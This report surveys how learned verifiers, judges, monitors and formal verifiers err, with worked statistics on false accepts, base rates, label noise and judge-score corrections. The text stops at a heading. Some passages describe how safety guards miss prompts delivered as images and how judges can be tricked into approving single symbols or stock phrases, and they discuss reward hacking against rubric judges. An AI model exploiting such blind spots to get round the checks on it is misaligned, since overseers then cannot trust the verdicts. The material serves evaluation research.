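# Learned verifiers, compounding error and the limits of formal verification for neural networks

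## What kinds of checkers are there, and what errors can they make?

Developers of AI systems often use one trained model to check another. A language model writes an answer, and a second model's verdict determines whether the answer goes to a customer, to a human expert or into the next round of training. These verdicts are sometimes wrong, and one line of research measures how often this happens and what happens when the errors accumulate. Another, formal verification, looks for a mathematical proof that a neural network has a stated property.

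In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and a verifier inside the agent, also working in prose, passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a clear grade to 200 of those. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that 137 of the 200 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

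The verifier was useful because it reduced the solutions to a number that a small team could read, but more than two thirds of those it passed were wrong. The team could not grade the outputs on all 700 problems, so nobody knows how many correct solutions the verifier rejected.

### From answer keys to proofs

Broadly, a checker is anything that accepts or rejects another system's output. Aletheia's verifier is a learned checker, meaning a trained model, but many checkers are ordinary programs.

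The simplest checkers use answer-matching rules. They extract the final answer from a response, standardize its format and compare it with an answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule sets for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. A rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found that a widely used library rejected some correct expressions when they were followed by a full stop. Another program in the same audit accepted 10,001 where the key had 10,000, because it tolerated relative errors of one part in ten thousand.

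Unit tests check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. They too can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of those tasks have tests that cover little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

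A learned judge is a language model that reads an answer and returns a verdict. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for instance, the judge received a multiple-choice question, the options and another model's choice, and returned "correct" or "incorrect" with an estimated probability. A reward model is similar but returns a score, which developers use to train models or select answers. Learned judges handle unusual phrasing better than fixed rules do, but they have weaknesses that a rule-writer would be unlikely to anticipate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions judges that can be made to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

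Monitors look for bad behaviour, such as a harmful request or a dangerous command from an AI agent. A monitor accepts something by letting it through and rejects it by flagging or blocking it. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) screens conversations first with a probe that takes little compute, then with a combination of the probe and a separate classifier. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, and that staff testing the system set off many of them on purpose.

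Proof checkers confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, but the proof must be written in a formal language such as Lean. These checkers have become important because AI systems now produce mathematics faster than people can read it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI published results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates, while about half of the 722 manuscripts in another OpenAI release were unverified when they came out.

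Finally, a formal verifier examines the network itself. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the field's annual competition, in which each tool receives a network, a precisely stated property and a time limit. For example, the network might classify handwritten digits, and the property might be that no change to one particular image, up to a set size, alters the predicted digit. The tool tries to prove that the property holds or to find a counterexample, but sometimes it does neither.

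### Counting errors in a hundred outputs

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are correct, and a checker goes through them all. The figures are invented.

| | Accepted | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 (false rejects) | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 (false accepts) | 30 | 40 |
| All | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The base rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that are correct before any checking, here 60%. A false accept is a wrong output that the checker passes. The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs that pass, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. A false reject is a correct output that the checker rejects. The true-accept rate, β, is the share of correct outputs that pass, here 54 out of 60, or 90%.

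Most users care about survivor accuracy, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which in this example is 54 out of 64, or about 84%. It also depends on the base rate, by Bayes' rule, so α is not the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Here α is 25%, but about 16% of accepted outputs are wrong.

Based on human grades, Aletheia's survivor accuracy is 63 out of 200, or 31.5%. We can't calculate α or β from these grades because both require counts from the rejected outputs. Every rate in the table also depends on the chosen standard of correctness. Aletheia's 31.5% counts answers that are technically correct. If only answers to Erdős's intended question count, survivor accuracy drops to 6.5% for the same verifier and outputs.

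A checker may also crash or run out of time and return no verdict, an outcome that doesn't fit in the four cells. Xin counts these cases separately. Otherwise, a program that crashed on every wrong answer would get an α of zero. One checker in that audit returned a verdict on only 87.3% of a set of correct answers, but every verdict it returned was right.

α is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a checker's errors are random or follow a pattern. The program that took 10,001 for 10,000 accepted 16% of the answers that were off by one, but it accepted none of them when the true answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. This is a blind spot, a kind of error that a checker accepts every time, however many times it is run.

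### Two meanings of "false positive"

The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in two literatures that deal with the same problem. In papers on verifiers, "positive" means judged correct, so a false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the term for faulty programs that pass their tests. *SLMJury* (2026) uses it for wrong solutions that a judge marks as correct, which made up 60–65% of the errors of the study's three best judges.

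In papers on monitoring, a positive verdict means "this is bad", so a false positive is a harmless action that the monitor stops. Verifier researchers would call the same error a false negative. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for AI agents, reports a false-positive rate of 36% in its strictest configuration, which blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions.

| | Papers on verifiers | Papers on monitoring |
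|---|---|---|
| False accept (bad output passes) | false positive | false negative, miss |
| False reject (good output refused) | false negative | false positive, false alarm |

"False accept" and "false reject" mean the same thing in both settings, so this report uses those terms from here on. A few papers already use them, including *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which explains its error counts as false acceptance of buggy code and false rejection of correct code.

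### How much a verdict tells

Neither α nor β alone shows whether a checker is any good. A program that rejects everything has a perfect α of zero. A program that accepts everything has a perfect β of one. What matters is the gap between them, which statisticians call the Youden index:

*J* = β − α

In the table, *J* is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, so the pass rate is 65 percentage points higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. When *J* is 0, correct and wrong outputs pass at the same rate, so the verdict gives no information about whether an output is correct. For example, a checker that passed 90% of both groups would accept 54 correct and 36 wrong outputs, and survivor accuracy would be 60%, the same as before checking. When *J* is negative, wrong outputs pass at a higher rate than correct ones.

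In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the checker as a noisy channel that sometimes flips the true label. They require the two error rates, α and 1 − β, to sum to less than 1, which is equivalent to requiring *J* to be above zero. They assume that each rate is the same for every item, but acknowledge that real checkers can violate this assumption.

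Some checkers used in practice have a *J* of exactly zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check the work of AI agents. In one batch of 222 programs, between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, rejected every test case, good or bad.

For a monitor, the equivalent figure is the share of harmful inputs blocked minus the share of harmless inputs blocked, or (1 − α) − (1 − β), which again equals β − α. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that two text-only guards scored zero on prompts delivered as images. Each blocked none of 100 harmful prompts and none of 200 harmless ones, because the pixels never reached them. The same guards worked on ordinary text, though their scores depended heavily on which harmless prompts were used for comparison. One guard scored 87 points against everyday prompts but only 22 against harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious.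 A checker's *J* on one test set may therefore not carry over to another.

All of these rates are defined for yes-or-no answers. Many learned checkers give a score instead, which developers often use to rank several outputs and keep the best. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish this ranking from verification, which accepts or rejects each output on its own against a standard of correctness. Ranking always picks a winner, even when every output is wrong. A checker that gives scores has an α and a β only once somebody sets a threshold for acceptance, and a higher threshold generally lowers both.

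### Soundness and completeness

Researchers in formal verification use different terms, but these fit the same table if we replace outputs with properties, which either hold or don't, and read "accepted" as "declared proved". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true. A sound verifier therefore makes no false accepts, so α is 0. They call a verifier complete if it declares every true property true, so β is 1.

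An incomplete verifier cannot prove some true properties. In those cases it usually returns "unknown". This is milder than a false reject because the result does not imply that the property fails, but the practical effect is much the same for someone who needs the proof.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because there are none to find when the property holds. It isn't sound, because the search may miss a counterexample.

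The developers of PyRAT, a tool in the 2025 competition, describe it as sound, and as complete "given enough time" for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of simple unit. But it can reach the competition's time limit before it finds an answer. The competition's scoring shows how the field weighs the possible failures. Kaulen and colleagues list 10 points for a correct result, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong result.

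A checker is sound only relative to its specification, the precise statement of the property and of the inputs it covers. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, meaning checkers with no false accepts, unlike unit tests and learned judges. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, certifies only the formal statement it is given. A careless translation can give that statement a meaning the problem's author never intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The kernel is correct to accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement, but for the person who posed the problem, this may well be a false accept.

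A learned checker judges one output at a time, and its good record on a thousand outputs is evidence, but not proof, that it will judge the next one correctly. A formal verifier makes a claim about every input in a set. For the digit classifier, the set contains every image within a distance ε of the original. That is far more images than anyone could test one by one, and a single misclassified image among them would make the claim false.

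## Why does a checker move uncertainty instead of removing it?

When a learned checker accepts an answer, the answer becomes more likely to be correct. We can calculate how much more likely with Bayes' rule if we know the base rate *p*, the true-accept rate β and the false-accept rate α. Uncertainty about the answer then becomes uncertainty about those three numbers. We estimate them from labeled samples, and the person or system that labels the samples can also be wrong.

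### Bayes' rule for one verdict

Of all the outputs a model produces, a share *p* is correct, and the checker accepts a share β of those. Correct outputs that pass therefore make up *p*β of the total. In the same way, wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − *p*)α. Survivor accuracy is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

survivor accuracy = *p*β / (*p*β + (1 − *p*)α)

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the number of correct outputs per wrong one. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives:

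odds after acceptance = *p*/(1 − *p*) × β/α

So an acceptance multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, β/α, whatever the odds were before. A checker with a β of 0.95 and an α of 0.30 has a ratio of about 3.2. Its effect at three base rates is as follows.

| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after | Survivor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 28.5 to 1 | 97% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
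| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 2.8 | 26% |

The checker is the same in every row. On easy questions, where the model is right nine times in ten, an accepted answer is almost certainly correct. On hard ones, where the model is right one time in ten, about three in four accepted answers are wrong. If a team tests a checker on easy problems and then uses it on hard ones, a larger share of the accepted answers will be wrong, even if α and β don't change.

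False rejects affect the accuracy of accepted outputs much less than false accepts do. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the middle row for a checker that never rejects a correct answer, and gets 76.9% instead of 76%. Halving α to 0.15 would raise the 76% to 86%. Since β can't exceed 1, β/α can't exceed 1/α, so a high ratio requires a low α.

This is also why *J*, the gap between β and α, doesn't determine survivor accuracy on its own. A second checker with a β of 0.66 and an α of 0.01 has the same *J* as the one in the table, 0.65, but its ratio of β to α is 66. At a base rate of 10%, its survivor accuracy is 88%, compared with 26% for the checker in the table. It also rejects a third of the correct answers, which may be acceptable if the model can produce more.

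### When bad cases are rare

People usually act on a monitor's rejections. Suppose a monitor checks a million interactions, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are bad. If it catches 95% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, it flags 95 bad interactions and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, so a reviewer has to read about 106 alarms to find each real one.

A better catch rate would hardly help. Raising it from 95% to 100% would add five real alarms and leave all 9,999 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

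Computer security had this problem long before language models did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only 66% of alarms were real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits what such a system can do.

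Axelsson also took studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If so, the monitor's β and α describe only part of the system, because a real alarm has no effect if nobody reads it.

A pass looks much more reliable than an alarm, since only about 1 in 198,000 of the interactions that the monitor lets through is bad. But 99.99% of the traffic let through would be harmless even if the monitor never raised an alarm, so a high share of harmless traffic after monitoring is weak evidence that the monitor works.

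### How well can anyone know α?

Measuring α requires collecting wrong outputs, running the checker on them and counting how many it accepts. If it accepts 6 out of 20, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% binomial confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. The checker could therefore plausibly reject as many as 88% of wrong outputs or as few as 46%.

Under Bayes' rule, that range for α produces a range for the error left after checking. At a base rate *p* of 90% and a β of 0.95, the remaining error is 1.4% if α is 12%, and 6% if α is 54%. The error before checking was 10%, so the checker cuts it by a factor of between 1.7 and 7. At a base rate of 50%, the remaining error is between 11% and 36%. These ranges are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that *p* and β are known.

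Even if the checker accepts none of *n* wrong outputs, α could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of α at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 20 wrong outputs with no false accepts, the limit is about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 wrong outputs with no false accepts.

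Estimating α to a given precision also takes more labelling as the model improves, because wrong outputs become rarer. Finding 300 errors requires labelling about 3,000 outputs if 10% are wrong, and about 30,000 if 1% are.

Han argues that planting errors to save money, instead of waiting for the model to make them, measures the wrong thing, because a checker may be excellent on random errors and poor on the ones its own generator tends to make, especially if the two models come from the same family. Reusing an old estimate also saves money, but the estimate can become wrong when the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose α rose from 32% to 83% as the generator it checked got stronger.

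The other option is to skip estimating α and label a random sample of accepted outputs. If all 300 outputs in a sample are correct, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. This is often the better plan because most users want to know the accuracy of accepted outputs. But the result depends on the base rate, so it no longer applies once the checker is used on harder questions or a different model. It also gives no information about the outputs the checker rejects.

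### The labels are wrong too

All of this assumes that the labels are right. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports errors in two widely used datasets. In HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong. In PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on the individual steps of mathematical solutions, about 20% of the labels are wrong. The survey also describes a study of a model's answers that had been marked wrong, which found that 16.4% of them were correct, because either the reference was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

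Labelling errors can make a checker's measured α much higher than its true α. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong outputs (α) and 95% of correct ones (β), and 16 of every 100 outputs labelled "wrong" are in fact correct. The checker accepts about 4 of the 84 real errors and about 15 of the 16 mislabelled answers. Its measured α is then 19%, nearly four times the true figure, and most of its apparent false accepts are correct answers that were mislabelled. More labels of the same quality would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

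An audit can also be biased in the checker's favor. If the reference solution and the checker both overlook an unusual input, the audit counts the checker's false accept as a correct verdict.

A second model could check the labels, but it has its own α and β, and estimating them requires labels. Agreement among many models does not guarantee a correct label either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each already classified. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and their answer matched the human majority on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 99.99%. People also disagree on some of these pairs, so part of the remaining 9% may be due more to the task than to the models.

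The regress stops when the verdict rests on something other than another model's output, but each way of stopping it has drawbacks. Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs somebody chose, so there must be enough of them. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates fell by as much as 29% when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. A laboratory can measure whether a predicted compound has the predicted melting point, but this takes equipment and time, and instruments also have errors, though these are usually smaller and better understood.

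A proof checker such as Lean gives the most reliable answer, provided that the formal statement matches the question. If a learned model writes that statement, the result again depends on a learned component. Gupta and Joshi describe one pipeline that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct.

Grading by human experts is often the only option for open-ended work, as it was in the Erdős project, but it is slow and expensive, and experts disagree with each other. Most statistical work on judges treats a settled human verdict as the truth, and the next part of this section does the same.

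### Correcting a biased judge's score

Developers often use a judge to score a whole model, without much caring about any single answer. They run the judge on thousands of answers and report the share it accepts, *q*. This number is generally not the model's accuracy. It contains the correct answers that passed and the wrong ones that passed:

*q* = *p*β + (1 − *p*)α = α + *pJ*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (β = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (α = 0.3). Its *J* is 0.6, so the accuracy it reports is 30% plus 0.6 times the true accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, which shrinks the difference between them from 70 points to 42. The two kinds of error cancel out only at a true accuracy of 75%; the judge overstates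 accuracy below that level and understates it above.

If we know α and β, we can solve the equation for *p*:

*p* = (*q* − α) / (β − α)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where *p* is the share of people who have a disease and *q* the share who test positive. If a judge with the rates above accepts 60% of answers, the correction gives a true accuracy of (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%.

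The correction divides by *J*, and this causes trouble when the judge is poor. Any error in *q* or α gets divided by *J* along with everything else. At a *J* of 0.6, a slip of 3 points in *q* moves the answer by 5 points. At a *J* of 0.1 it moves the answer by 30. In the variance, which is in squared units, the factor is 1/*J*². Lee and colleagues write it as

variance of *p* ≈ [ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²α(1 − α)/*m*₀ + *p*²β(1 − β)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

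where *n* is the number of answers that only the judge has seen, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers with human labels. Judge verdicts are cheap, so a developer can make the first term as small as they like. The other two shrink only when people label more answers. At a *J* of zero, no formula can recover *p* from *q*.

In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues' corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except when the true accuracy was near one of the few values where the judge's errors cancel out.

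Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, uses the same labels without estimating α and β. It measures how far the judge overcounts on the labelled answers and subtracts that from the judge's score on the rest. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of a large set of answers. On 200 other answers from the same source, it accepts 122, while people accept 101. The judge has overcounted by 21 in 200, or 10.5 points, so the estimate is 49.5%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts a weight between zero and one according to how informative they are. If the verdicts are useless, the weight goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

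Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. We can calculate the difference for Lee and colleagues' judge by assuming that the true accuracy is 50%, people label 200 answers and the judge evaluates an unlimited number.

| Use of the 200 labels | 95% margin of error |
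|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 9 points |
| Labels alone, no judge | ± 7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 6 points |
| PPI++ | ± 5.5 points |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, this judge gives a worse estimate than the 200 labelled answers alone. The correction uses the labels only to estimate α and β, even though the labelled answers are also a sample of the model's work. Real judges can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues tested seven of them on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none of the corrected estimates had a smaller variance than human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, one judge's corrected estimate did.

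The older method has an advantage when the labelled answers come from somewhere else, such as last year's test set. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the base rate changes, as long as α and β stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased because it subtracts the judge's overcount, which depends on the base rate. The judge in the table overcounts by 20 points when a quarter of answers are correct and by 10 points when half are. If the labels came from a set with a quarter correct and were used to correct the score on a set with half correct, the method would subtract 20 points instead of 10, and its estimate would be 10 points too low.

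Assuming that α and β are the same for every model can make the corrected estimate worse than the raw one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One of the judges had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single α and β for both models put it 33 points behind. The correction's 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, excluded the true difference.

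Using separate rates for each model removed the confident error but produced an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the lead, at 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting α, β and *J* for each model with intervals, stating whether the models share calibration labels, and making a weaker claim when *J* is low or differs between models.

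When labels are very scarce, some researchers accept a little bias in return for a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) first uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates. It then finds the accuracy and error rates that best fit all the data, while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% in a version that treats the judge's confident and hesitant verdicts separately.

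*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Researchers often show that their LLM judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then treat its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's simulations suggest that high agreement does not prevent spurious findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial" agreement produced a highly statistically significant difference where none existed.

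### How many labels can a judge save?

If a judge can't replace human labels, it may at least reduce the number needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out by how much. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For the judge in the table above ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels do the work of 320.

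Their main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it judges, then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, the judge is no more accurate than a program that accepts every answer, which has a *J* of zero. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are false rejects. Even then, ρ² is only 0.44, and each label counts for 1.8. The gain is limited because the wrong answers carry most of the information but are rare, and the judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers.

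In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving was usually smaller than the limit of a factor of two. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts exceeded that limit only when a leading model judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. They also show how a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the answer key for a yes-or-no test, and the models being tested get right everything that the judge gets right, plus some more. Every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model, so the most accurate model ranks last.

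Dorner and colleagues point out that this limit applies when judging is about as hard as answering. Where a solution is much easier to check than to find, a judge may be more reliable than the model it checks, and the saving in labels can be larger. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. By the formula, those values correspond to savings of 40% and 20% of the labels.

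### Showing that failures are very rare

The rule of three becomes a serious obstacle when a use requires failure rates far below those in these examples. The classic papers on this problem, both from 1993, are by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. Both deal with software on which lives depend, such as flight controls, where a common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation.

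To support that target by testing alone, at 95% confidence, the software would have to run for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if all we know about a system is that it has run for some length of time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about even, so a year of faultless operation is decent evidence for another year but almost none for a hundred thousand years.

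The same arithmetic applies to a model's outputs. Showing that fewer than one in a million is dangerous takes about three million graded outputs, none of them dangerous. At five minutes each, that is 250,000 hours, or 125 years of work for one person. The outputs must also come from a fair sample of the inputs the model will face in use, and each new version of the model needs a new sample of outputs.

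A learned checker could do the grading. If it misses 30% of dangerous outputs, 4.3 million clean verdicts are needed instead of three million. But this calculation requires the checker's miss rate on the particular dangerous outputs in question. If they are so rare that nobody has seen one yet, there are no examples from which to estimate that rate.

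## How often do learned checkers err, and what does it depend on?

Catastrophic failures may be too rare to count, but checkers make many mistakes on ordinary tasks, which researchers have counted on fixed sets of outputs. Gupta and Joshi's survey collects many of these counts, and the table below draws directly on some of the original studies.

Cai and colleagues ran a rule checker and a language-model verifier on one model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and programming tasks (APPS). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested judges that apply rubrics, lists of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. *FinVerBench* (2026) includes a program that checks financial statements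 against 15 accounting rules.

| Task | Checker | Study | Source of truth | Wrong outputs accepted (α) | Correct outputs rejected (1 − β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Rule checker | Cai and colleagues, 2025 | Reference answers | 0% | ≥ 10.4% |
| MATH-500 | Language-model verifier | Cai and colleagues, 2025 | Reference answers | ≥ 40% | ≥ 24% |
| GSM8K | Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025 | Correct answers and altered copies | 2.0% | 39.2% |
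| GSM8K | Reward model Llama3.1-8B-ORM | El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025 | Correct answers and altered copies | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| APPS | Reward model RM-Mistral-7B | El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025 | Correct programs and copies with added bugs | 53% | 23.3% |
| Medical rubrics | GPT-4o-mini | Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 | Majority of three leading models | ≥ 11.0% | ≥ 7.5% |
| Medical rubrics | GPT-OSS-120B | Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 | Majority of three leading models | ≥ 4.9% | ≥ 3.3% |
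| Science rubrics | GPT-4o-mini | Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 | Majority of three leading models | ≥ 20.7% | ≥ 5.4% |
| Science rubrics | GPT-OSS-120B | Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 | Majority of three leading models | ≥ 5.6% | ≥ 2.5% |
| Financial statements | 15 accounting rules | *FinVerBench*, 2026 | Errors of known type | 0% to 86%, by type of error | 0% |

The "≥" marks minimum values, because two of the studies report errors as a share of all outputs. Cai and colleagues report 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects for the language-model verifier, or 168 and 81 of the 500 answers. At least 81 answers were therefore correct and at most 419 were wrong, so α is at least 168/419, or 40%. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o-mini (10.3% and 6.8% on medical rubrics, 19.8% and 4.4% on science) are also shares of all outputs, since each pair adds up to 100% with the rate of agreement.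 Gupta and Joshi's survey lists these shares next to true error rates, which makes the checkers look better than they were.

The language-model verifier was useless on MATH-500. It gave the wrong verdict on 249 of 500 answers, about as often as random guessing would. Those counts can't produce a *J* above 0.04, whatever the split between correct and wrong answers. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. The verifier accepted a response in which the model miscopied the question and then printed dozens of empty answer boxes.

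AceMath-7B-RM errs in the opposite direction, with very few false accepts (2.0%) and a great many false rejects. Both rates depend on the threshold that El Mansouri and colleagues chose for turning its scores into verdicts. They also made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, so the 2.0% may not hold for mistakes a model makes on its own.

For the rubric judges, "wrong" means that most of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 denied credit. The panel models also make mistakes, but they agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Another judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was much more lenient than the panel. On medical rubrics, it gave credit that the panel denied on 37.1% of all criteria and did the reverse on only 1.0%.

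### Why rules mostly reject and judges mostly accept

Most errors made by an answer-matching rule are false rejects, because a correct answer can take many forms and the rule accepts only those its author thought of. Wrong answers rarely match the key by accident.

*TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and counted an answer as correct if two language models both judged it correct. The most common causes of false rejects were differences in language, formatting and notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. The false-reject rate is the share of correct answers that are rejected, so it also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted. If a checker accepts 60 of 100 answers, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the other 40 are correct, it has rejected about 15 of 75 correct answers, or 20%.

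Rule-based checkers also do worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that on general science questions, where answers are often phrases, these checkers recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

One way to reduce false rejects is to send the answers that the rules reject to a language model. Huang and colleagues tried this with a reasoning model of 7 billion parameters. It recovered 59% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, but 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The rules alone had accepted almost no wrong answers.

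A generative judge, one that writes out its reasoning before a verdict, errs in the other direction because it interprets answers too generously. From training runs with two different judges, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge gave credit that all three panel members refused. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, and grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, often by inferring it from context. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges.

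Some false accepts have little to do with the content of an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept an average of 81% of wrong responses and GPT-4o to accept 15%.

### Programs that accept too much

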